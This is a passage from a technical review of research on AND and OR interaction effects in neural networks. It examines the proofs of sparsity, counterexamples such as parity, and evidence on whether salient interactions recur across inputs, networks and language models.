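| Average count, monotonic inputs | 29.06 | 50.71 | 30.16 |
| Average count, other inputs | 42.67 | 79.71 | 65.94 |

Inputs that fail the monotonicity condition have 47% to 119% more salient effects, so monotonicity goes with sparser explanations. But it isn't necessary for sparsity, since 79.71 effects are still only 8% of the 1,024 subsets. Some of the difference may come from the cutoff. If these inputs have weaker effects overall, a cutoff at 5% of the largest effect is lower for them, so more small effects count as salient.

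The counts in the bound table seem to cover only monotonic inputs, since OPT-1.3B's 28.73 is below the averages for both groups. Weighting the two groups' averages by their shares gives better estimates of the average over all the sentences tested: about 30 for OPT-1.3B, 55 for LLaMA-7B and 35 for Aquila-7B.

The percentages are probably too high for ordinary text. Ren and colleagues first discarded sentences for which the model predicted a stop word such as "the". They also discarded sentences where unmasking the ten words raised the output by less than 1 for OPT-1.3B, 2 for LLaMA-7B or 3 for Aquila-7B. The second filter removes every sentence whose output is lower with all ten words visible than with all of them masked, and such sentences can't be monotonic. Because the thresholds differ, the three models' percentages are also based on somewhat different sentences.

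Ren and colleagues attribute the failures to language models that haven't fully converged, but negation could also cause them. For "not very good", the average log odds of a positive review go from 0 to 0.63, 0.50 and −0.28 as more words become visible. Explaining the log odds of a negative review instead reverses the signs, so the average falls before it rises. The network in this example fails the condition because it handles negation correctly.

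The evidence for the order limit is that high-order effects were close to zero in the three language models. Ren and colleagues measured these effects after fitting both AND and OR effects and removing noise. High-order effects accumulate the most noise, so this procedure shrinks them in particular, and the raw dividends might support the limit less strongly.

### How later papers use the proof

The 2026 paper on fine-tuning by Zhang and colleagues describes the conditions as sufficient and then checks sparsity empirically. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* also restates the conditions and reports that a compact set of strong interactions dominates language models' predictions in practice. It is right to pair the proof with empirical evidence in this way, because the proof can't replace counting the significant interactions.

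*Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) summarises the result more loosely, as a proof that only about n^p interactions are salient, with p between 1.5 and 2. For ten variables this would be 32 to 100 interactions, which happens to be close to many measured counts. But the summary omits δ, the cutoff and the cancellation ratio, and its range for p is higher than the original paper's averages of 1.11 to 1.18.

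*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* extends the proof to OR effects, on the grounds that they are AND effects with masking reversed. But the conditions must be reversed too, so the polynomial limit requires that masking just one variable cause a reasonable share of the total drop in output. A network whose output doesn't change when any one word is masked fails this condition, though it does well on the original. The conditions would also have to hold separately for the AND and OR parts of the output, whereas Ren and colleagues tested the whole output.

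### The 2026 version

In August 2026, Zhang and colleagues replaced the three conditions with two. They keep monotonicity and add smoothness, which limits how abruptly the average output can change its rate of increase:

$$|\bar v(k+2) - 2\bar v(k+1) + \bar v(k)| \le \frac{C}{n}$$

Here v̄(k) is the average output with k variables visible, on a scale where the fully masked output is 0 and the output with all variables visible is below 1. If the average rises by the same amount with each added variable, the left side is zero.

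Smoothness excludes outputs that depend mainly on one AND pattern with many variables. With ten variables, a ten-way AND effect of nearly 1 leaves the average at 0 until the last variable appears, so C would have to be nearly 10. A ten-way OR effect makes the average jump just as suddenly when the first variable appears. Each of these functions has only one effect, so smoothness, like monotonicity, isn't necessary for sparsity.

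The new upper bound on the number of salient AND and OR effects is

$$U = \frac{M}{\eta\,\varepsilon}$$

where ε is the tolerance, which is also the cutoff. M no longer means the maximum order. It is now the smallest total of absolute order sums that can reproduce the averages to within ε. The ratio η compares the total of the absolute order sums with the total of the absolute effects, over all orders and both types. If the network's own order sums have a larger total than M, the number of salient effects could exceed U, so the formula is safe only when the two totals match.

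Zhang and colleagues did not derive η. They measured it:

| | Mean η | Inputs with η above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 0.376 | 96.6% |
| Image networks | 0.247 | 86.9% |

These values suggest that cancellation is usually moderate. But the AND-OR fit minimises the total absolute effect, which is the denominator of η, so the method pushes η up. About 13% of image inputs still have an η of 0.1 or less, which makes the bound at least ten times M/ε.

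The researchers estimated the typical size of M by simulation. For each choice of n, C and ε, they drew 10,000 random sequences of averages that meet both criteria and calculated M for each. The 95th percentile was at most 7.8 in one group of settings and at most 108.5 in another. They call M a practical estimator of sparsity and point out that it is tiny compared with the 2ⁿ⁺¹ possible AND and OR effects.

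That comparison is too generous, because the bound is M divided by ηε. With η = 0.376 and a tolerance ε of 0.02, the bound is about 133 times M. If the averages rise evenly from 0 to 1, M is about 1, and the bound is a useful 133. If M is 7.8, the bound is about 1,040, or half of the 2,048 possible effects for ten variables. The measured averages of 10.2 to 79.1 effects are below both figures, so the networks are sparser than the bound guarantees.

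This version proves only how the count follows from the averages and the cancellation. The values of M are simulated, and the averages in real networks may not resemble uniform random draws. Whether the criteria hold has to be tested, and Zhang and colleagues report that they do for most inputs. For image networks, they checked this with 13 variables, made by pairing neighbouring blocks so that the whole 5×5 grid could be masked. That masking differs from the one used for the counts, which masked only ten blocks and left the other fifteen visible.

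### Parity and periodic outputs

Some functions have many large effects however well a network learns them. Examples include OR functions over many variables, when described with AND effects alone, and random noise. The parity function is a cleaner example because it is exact and has a one-line rule: the output is 1 if the number of visible variables is odd and 0 if it is even.

A single variable has an effect of 1. A pair has 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, and a triple has +4. In general, the effect of a set of k variables is

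$$I(S) = (-1)^{k+1}\, 2^{k-1}$$

so the full set of ten has an effect of −512. None of the 1,023 effects is zero, and their absolute values sum to 29,524, although the output never exceeds 1. Even with a cutoff at 5% of the largest effect, 386 effects are salient, all of order six or higher. Using OR effects alone doesn't help, because they have the same sizes with the opposite signs.

Parity violates all three of the 2023 conditions. Its averages alternate between 0 and 1, so they are not monotonic. They are zero at every even number of variables, so no value of p works. Its highest-order effect is also its largest. All effects of the same order have the same sign, so η is 1 or −1 and cancellation within an order isn't the problem.

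The same function is very sparse in Fourier terms. Apart from its average, it has a single nonzero coefficient, on the full set of ten. Parity is better described as containing one pattern that AND effects represent very inefficiently, although Ren and colleagues write that it contains no inference patterns. A high count of salient interactions therefore does not prove that a network's rule is complicated.

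They also trained a network with three layers of 100 neurons to judge whether a sequence of ten binary digits contains an odd number of ones. It reached 100% accuracy on its 1,000 training sequences, and p was between 9.9 and 19.7. Even with p = 9.9, n^p is about 8 billion, so the theorem is not useful for a network with only 1,024 possible effects. They report p for this network but not the number of salient effects, so the experiment shows only that the guarantee is lost.

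Their other example is a periodic output, with v equal to the sine of the sum of the visible variables. The effects are dense, making this a counterexample, only if the input covers enough of the sine's cycle. If each of ten variables adds 90 degrees, the output goes 0, 1, 0, −1 and repeats. The ten-way effect is −32, and 758 effects exceed 5% of the largest. If each variable adds only 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), the sine rises steadily as all ten are added. Each variable then has an effect of about 0.1, every interaction is about 0.001 or smaller, and only the ten single-variable effects are salient.

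### Untrained and overfitted networks

Ren and colleagues write that sparsity comes essentially from the task, not the architecture. Their proof uses only average outputs, so it applies to any architecture, and they also found fairly sparse effects in LSTMs, an older type of language network. But a network's interaction effects can change greatly during training, even though its architecture and task stay the same.

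Cheng and colleagues (2025) model the effects in a network with random weights as normally distributed noise. The positive and negative strengths at each order are then both proportional to the number of sets of that order, which peaks at order five for ten variables. If the 252 fifth-order effects were independent with a mean of zero, η would typically be about 1/√252, or 0.06. Such a network could have hundreds of large effects that almost cancel in the averages, much like the example with 636 effects.

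Experiments on image networks are consistent with this. As in the VGG-16 training run on Tiny-ImageNet, the more complicated effects faded early and returned with overfitting. The returning effects were concentrated in the middle orders and largely offset one another. Adding random noise to a trained network's weights or altering its inputs to mislead it had a similar result. In both cases, more noise produced stronger middle-order effects.

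BERT-Medium, a small language model, was an exception because it had mainly low-order effects from the start of this training. Cheng and colleagues suggest that it had already learned these effects in pre-training, so it would not have started out like a network with random weights.

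## Whether salient interactions recur across inputs and models

The effects add up to the output for any function, so a large effect might be a by-product of the arithmetic rather than something the network learned. In their 2023 paper on symbolic concepts, Li and Zhang answer this objection by checking whether the same interactions are salient across inputs and networks. If 40 of a thousand possible sets are salient on one photograph by chance, few of those 40 should be salient on the next photograph or in a second network trained for the same task.

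Recurrence can also have trivial causes. A network is a fixed function that usually responds similarly to similar inputs, so some sets would recur across inputs even before training. Agreement between networks is harder to attribute to such causes, because two networks with different random starting weights share little beyond their task, their training data and the experimenter's method of masking inputs.

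### One network, many inputs

In the newest test across inputs, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a ResNet-50 that detects glasses, using 50 faces with glasses from the celebrity photo collection CelebA, and a PointNet, using 100 motorbikes from ShapeNet. The variables were nine labelled parts of each face or motorbike, so they corresponded across inputs. For each network, they put the 100 most frequently salient interactions into a dictionary, then calculated the share of each input's salient interactions that the dictionary contained. The average was 83.0% for the faces and 68.7% for the motorbikes. Li and Zhang's 2023 version used a wider mix of tables and images, and 30 to 100 interactions usually contained more than 60% to 80% of the salient ones.

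Nine variables have 511 nonempty subsets, which gives 1,022 possible AND and OR interactions, so a random dictionary of 100 would cover about 10% of the salient ones. The real dictionary would cover more than that even by chance, because it contains the most frequent interactions from the same inputs used to measure its coverage. If each of the 50 faces had 40 salient interactions drawn at random, the 100 most frequent would cover about 23%. Both published figures are far above 23%, so chance doesn't explain them.

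A dictionary of low-order sets is a stronger baseline. Nine single variables and 36 pairs make 90 AND and OR effects, which can be listed without running a network. This list covers exactly the share of salient interactions that involve one or two variables. If that share were around 80%, the list would do about as well on the faces as the real dictionary did. An additive network has only single-variable effects, so a dictionary would cover all of them even though the network has no interactions. Coverage of sets with three or more variables would be better evidence of recurrence, because there are 466 such sets and two inputs are much less likely to share them by default.

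Each of these tests also uses inputs from only one category. For tic-tac-toe, Li and Zhang analysed only winning boards with a complete middle row. High coverage on those boards means that the network handles that one winning pattern consistently. Covering all eight winning lines with one small dictionary would be harder.

### Consistency of sign

An interaction that raised the score on half of the motorbikes and lowered it on the other half would recur without meaning much. For each interaction, Li and Zhang therefore count the inputs on which it has a salient positive effect, m⁺, and a salient negative effect, m⁻, and take the larger share:

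$$\beta = \frac{\max(m^+, m^-)}{m^+ + m^-}$$

The average weights each interaction by how often it is salient, so it equals the share of all salient appearances that have the interaction's usual sign. This share was usually above 0.8. In PointNet, for example, the light, front wheel and middle frame together had a positive effect on all five motorbikes shown, while the handle, front wheel and front frame together usually had a negative one.

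Even if its signs were coin tosses, an interaction that is salient on ten inputs would score 0.62 on average, and one that is salient on a single input always scores 1. An average of 0.8 is clearly better than chance, but it still means that one appearance in five has the less common sign.

Li and Zhang call β "discrimination power", which slightly overstates what it measures, because all the inputs belong to the class in question. An effect that raises the score for glasses on every face with glasses might raise it just as much on faces without them.

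### Two networks, one input

Li and Zhang also compared pairs of networks trained for the same task, some with the same architecture but different starting weights, others with different architectures. As they raised the first network's cutoff from 5% to 30% of its largest effect, the share of its salient interactions that were also salient in the second network rose from about 0.5 to 0.95. Random lists of the same sizes usually overlapped by less than 0.05.

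Random lists are too weak a baseline, because real lists contain mostly small sets of variables and few such sets exist. Suppose two networks with nine variables each have 40 salient AND interactions: all nine single variables, 20 of the 36 pairs and 11 of the 84 triples. If each network's pairs and triples were chosen at random, the lists would still overlap by about 54% on average, close to the measured value at the loosest cutoff. The 95% overlap at the strictest cutoff is stronger evidence, but it could come largely from strong single-variable effects. The comparison also ignores sign, so an interaction counts as shared even if it raises one network's output and lowers the other's.

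Interactions extracted from two different networks shouldn't match more closely than two extractions from the same network, yet Chen and colleagues got only a 21% match from two extractions on one BERT model. The many small effects in their top-100 lists probably explain part of this discrepancy. Li and Zhang's usual starting value of zero for γ may explain another part. If they used it for both networks, the method would tend to break ties the same way, adding agreement unrelated to what the networks learned.

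Chen and colleagues address the ambiguity by extracting interactions from several networks at once. For AND effects, the main term they minimise is

$$\sum_{S} \max_i \big|I^{(i)}(S)\big|$$

where i runs over the networks. A matching term covers OR effects, and a smaller penalty applies to the total size of all the effects. Since only the largest effect on each set counts in the main term, a second network can have an effect on the same set at no extra cost there.

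For example, suppose two networks both add 1 for each of two independent words. Either two single-word effects or an AND and an OR effect on the pair would explain this equally well. The main term is 4 if the method picks different explanations for the two networks, and 2 if it picks the same one. The joint method therefore shows that the two networks behave identically, which separate extractions could miss.

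In experiments, the joint method found more shared interactions than separate extraction did between two BERT models, between LLaMA and OPT-1.3B, and between two image networks. This is partly due to the method's objective, which favours shared interactions. The effects must still reproduce each network's outputs, which limits how much agreement the method can create, but among explanations that fit equally well, it selects those that agree more. Running it on a trained network together with an untrained one would show how much agreement the objective creates by itself.

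### Language models

Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama-8B, and Phi-4 with DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen-14B. They counted an interaction as shared if it was salient in both models and had the same sign. In both pairs, the models shared a high proportion of their interaction strength, especially at orders one and two. Orders eight to ten had too few interactions to draw firm conclusions.

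*Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* extends this to 15 open models, from BERT-Large to Gemma-3-12B, with ten words masked in each prompt. For each prediction, the models shared 2 to 22 interactions and did not share 58 to 78, so by count at most just over a quarter were shared. Two unrelated lists of 80, drawn from the 2,046 possible effects, would have about three in common, or one or two with matching signs. Sharing 2 interactions is therefore close to chance, and sharing 22 is well above it.

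By contribution to the output, the models look much more alike. The paper adds up the shared effects and the non-shared effects separately, and calculates

$$\kappa = \frac{|v_{\text{shared}}|}{|v_{\text{shared}}| + |v_{\text{non-shared}}|}$$

Between pairs of the more advanced models, including pairs from different families, κ ranged from 60.99% to 77.46%. The paper describes this as more than two thirds of the score, but the lower part of the range falls short of that. BERT-Large, RoBERTa-Large and Falcon-7B had less in common with the others. BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large learned to fill in missing words rather than continue a text, so the difference may reflect their training objective as well as their ability.

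Much of the gap between the counts and κ arises because positive and negative effects cancel in κ. Suppose a model has five shared effects of +0.6 and 60 non-shared effects, 35 of +0.1 and 25 of −0.1. The shared effects sum to 3 and the others to 1, so κ is 75%. But the shared effects make up only a third of the total strength and 8% of the interactions.

The paper treats effects that cancel as closer to noise than to meaningful patterns. This is plausible for many tiny effects, but cancellation alone is weak evidence of noise. In the three-word example, about 95% of the strength cancels, mostly because "not good" correctly reverses the effect of "good".

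The choice of which prediction to explain also favours agreement between models. Zhang and colleagues explain a token that both models rank first, and the cross-model paper picks the token with the best combined rank. Models that give the same answer are more likely to share salient interactions. Both papers also cite Chen and colleagues for their extraction method. If they used the joint objective, it produced some of the overlap.

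*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* found much weaker recurrence within one model. When reformatting the prompt changed the model's answer, about half of the salient interactions reversed sign, as expected by chance. Only 2.7% to 6.8% kept their sign and stayed within a factor of two of their original size. Even when the answer stayed the same, most salient interactions were unstable.

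The paper's sensitivity score runs from 0 to 2, and average scores for 50 models ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. An effect that shrinks to 22% of its size scores about 1.268, so even the most stable model's effects changed a great deal. Models were more stable when they were larger, fine-tuned, or given worked examples in the prompt.

This is compatible with a κ of 60% to 77% because the sensitivity score weights every salient interaction equally, including the many just above the cutoff, whereas a few strong effects can dominate κ. Low-order interactions were also the most stable across prompts. However, the ambiguity of the AND-OR split could make effects look unstable, so it would help to run the extraction twice on an unchanged prompt and check the score.

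### A network trained on the other half of the data

Two networks trained on the same images could learn the same interaction only because of chance patterns in those images. *Technical Report* (2025) introduced a test that compares a network with a baseline network trained on the testing data. Zhang and colleagues apply the same idea to Tiny-ImageNet by splitting its training set into two equal halves, training one VGG-16 on each, and treating the second half as the testing set. A salient interaction in the first network counts as generalizable if it is also salient, with the same sign, in the second.

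The results are shares of interaction strength, so large effects count for more:

| Interactions in the first network | Share of strength also in the second |
|---|---|
| Order one | over 70% |
| Order six | 32.75% |
| Positive effects | 42.7% |
| Negative effects | 31.6% |

Most of the first network's interaction strength therefore did not reappear in another network with the same architecture and new data from the same source, even though that strength came only from effects that had passed the cutoff.

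Agreement does decline with order, but the decline is hard to interpret because the agreement expected by chance also falls. Ten variables have only ten single-variable sets. Suppose nine of the ten are salient in each network, and nine in ten of those effects are positive. If the two networks were otherwise unrelated, they would still agree on about 74% of the salient effects. At order six, there are 420 possible AND and OR effects. If each network had ten salient ones at random, they would share about 2%. The 32.75% at order six may therefore be stronger evidence of shared learning than the 70% at order one, provided the extraction didn't produce the agreement.

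Negative effects could similarly have a lower share because more of their strength is in high-order interactions, which generalize less well, even if sign itself made no difference. Comparing positive and negative effects of the same order avoids this problem.

An interaction that two networks don't share is also not necessarily overfitted. Two networks can recognise the same bird from different cues, such as the beak and the wing, and both cues can work on new images. Different starting weights alone might lead the networks to use different cues. Training two networks on the same half of the data, with different starting weights, would separate this effect from that of the data. Networks trained on different halves can also share interactions that reflect quirks of the dataset, because both halves come from it. If most boats in Tiny-ImageNet are on blue water, both networks may rely on the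 water.

Another approach keeps the network fixed and compares training inputs with test inputs. Cheng and colleagues average each interaction's effect over each set, keeping positive and negative parts separate. They take the smaller and the larger of each interaction's two averages, then divide the sum of the smaller values by the sum of the larger ones. If two interactions average 0.5 and 0.1 on training inputs and 0.3 and 0.2 on test inputs, the similarity is (0.3 + 0.1)/(0.5 + 0.2), or about 0.57. *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations* (2025) uses this kind of measure on three image networks and a small BERT model, and reports that low-order interactions carry over to test inputs better than high-order ones.

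Some of that difference could be sampling error. There are many more sets of five variables than single variables, and each set of five is salient less often, so two random samples of training inputs would also match less well at high orders.

### Why a large effect can be an overfitted one

The size of an effect depends on how far the network had to move its output, and memorising an odd example can require a large move. Suppose someone has labelled a photograph of a fox as a dog, and the network's usual patterns put the log odds of "dog" at −4. To fit the label with log odds of 2, training has to add 6, which it can do by using a combination of patches found only in that photograph. The resulting effect of 6 may well be the largest on that photograph, so it would pass any cutoff for salience even though it would be of no use on any other image.

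A combination of six patches is much more likely than a single patch to be unique to one photograph. This may be why complex interactions grow during overfitting, a pattern that *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (2024) also finds. But an interaction's order, the number of patches it combines, is only a rough guide to whether it generalizes. Cheng and colleagues write that they can't use the distribution an interaction belongs to to guarantee that it will generalize or that it won't.

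### Wrong labels, noisy inputs and a colour shortcut

Li and Zhang also tried to stop salient interactions from recurring. They trained small five-layer networks to predict a phone's location from a table of wifi signal strengths, with a new network for each experiment. In one series of experiments, they gave random labels to a growing share of the training rows. In another, they replaced each row x with (1−δ)x + δε, where ε is random noise and δ sets its weight.

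In both series, dictionaries covered fewer of the salient interactions as corruption increased, and the signs became less consistent. This is the best answer to the objection that recurrence comes from arithmetic alone. The effects add up to the output just as exactly in a network trained on random labels, so arithmetic alone can't explain the decline.

The label experiment is easier to interpret than the one with noisy rows. Noisy rows differ more from one another, so if Li and Zhang measured the interactions on those rows, the interactions would recur less often even if the network hadn't changed. The wifi table also has only seven columns, which give 127 possible AND effects. Repeating the experiments with a language model or a large image network would give more convincing evidence.

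In the third experiment, Li and Zhang tested the effect of colour as a shortcut. They trained image networks to distinguish birds from patches of background, then recoloured the images so that every bird was blue and every background was red. The networks they list reached 96% accuracy or slightly less on the original images and 100% on the recoloured ones. After recolouring, interactions among several image parts usually made up a smaller share of the total effect, because one blue part was enough to identify a bird and the networks no longer needed to combine parts such as a head and a wing.

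Li and Zhang list reliance on a shortcut as a case in which a network doesn't learn transferable concepts, but the effects that remain should transfer very well. A blue part would raise the score for "bird" on every image, both in this network and in any other trained on the same colours. A network that relies on a shortcut could therefore pass the tests across inputs, across models and with a second half of the data. An experimenter would have to use images where the shortcut fails, such as birds in their natural colours, to detect the problem.

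### Evidence from other groups

As with the counts of salient interactions, nearly all of this evidence comes from Quanshi Zhang's group. The study of prompt sensitivity comes from Tongji University, but its corresponding author, Wen Shen, co-wrote the 2023 proof of sparsity with Zhang.

Work from other groups provides less direct evidence about recurrence. In Gao and Sun's LENS test, a second insurance model reproduced one strong interaction well and another hardly at all. The two sentiment models that Janizek and colleagues compared gave different results for "not bad". Both findings suggest that recurrence varies a lot between interactions and between models. Neither study uses AND and OR effects, so neither is a replication.

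Some of the sharpest criticism comes from within the group. Chen and colleagues, who reported the 21% overlap, write that the earlier extraction methods don't guarantee interactions that carry over between networks. Li and Zhang conclude that it is still hard to call interactions an essential explanation of a network, and Zhang and colleagues accept that AND and OR effects are only one possible way to represent what a network does.

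Li and Zhang have released their code, as have Chen and colleagues, and the networks in the 2023 tests are small, so another laboratory could repeat those tests with little compute. The most useful additions would be an untrained network, random lists matched by order, and a second extraction from each network to show how much agreement is possible.
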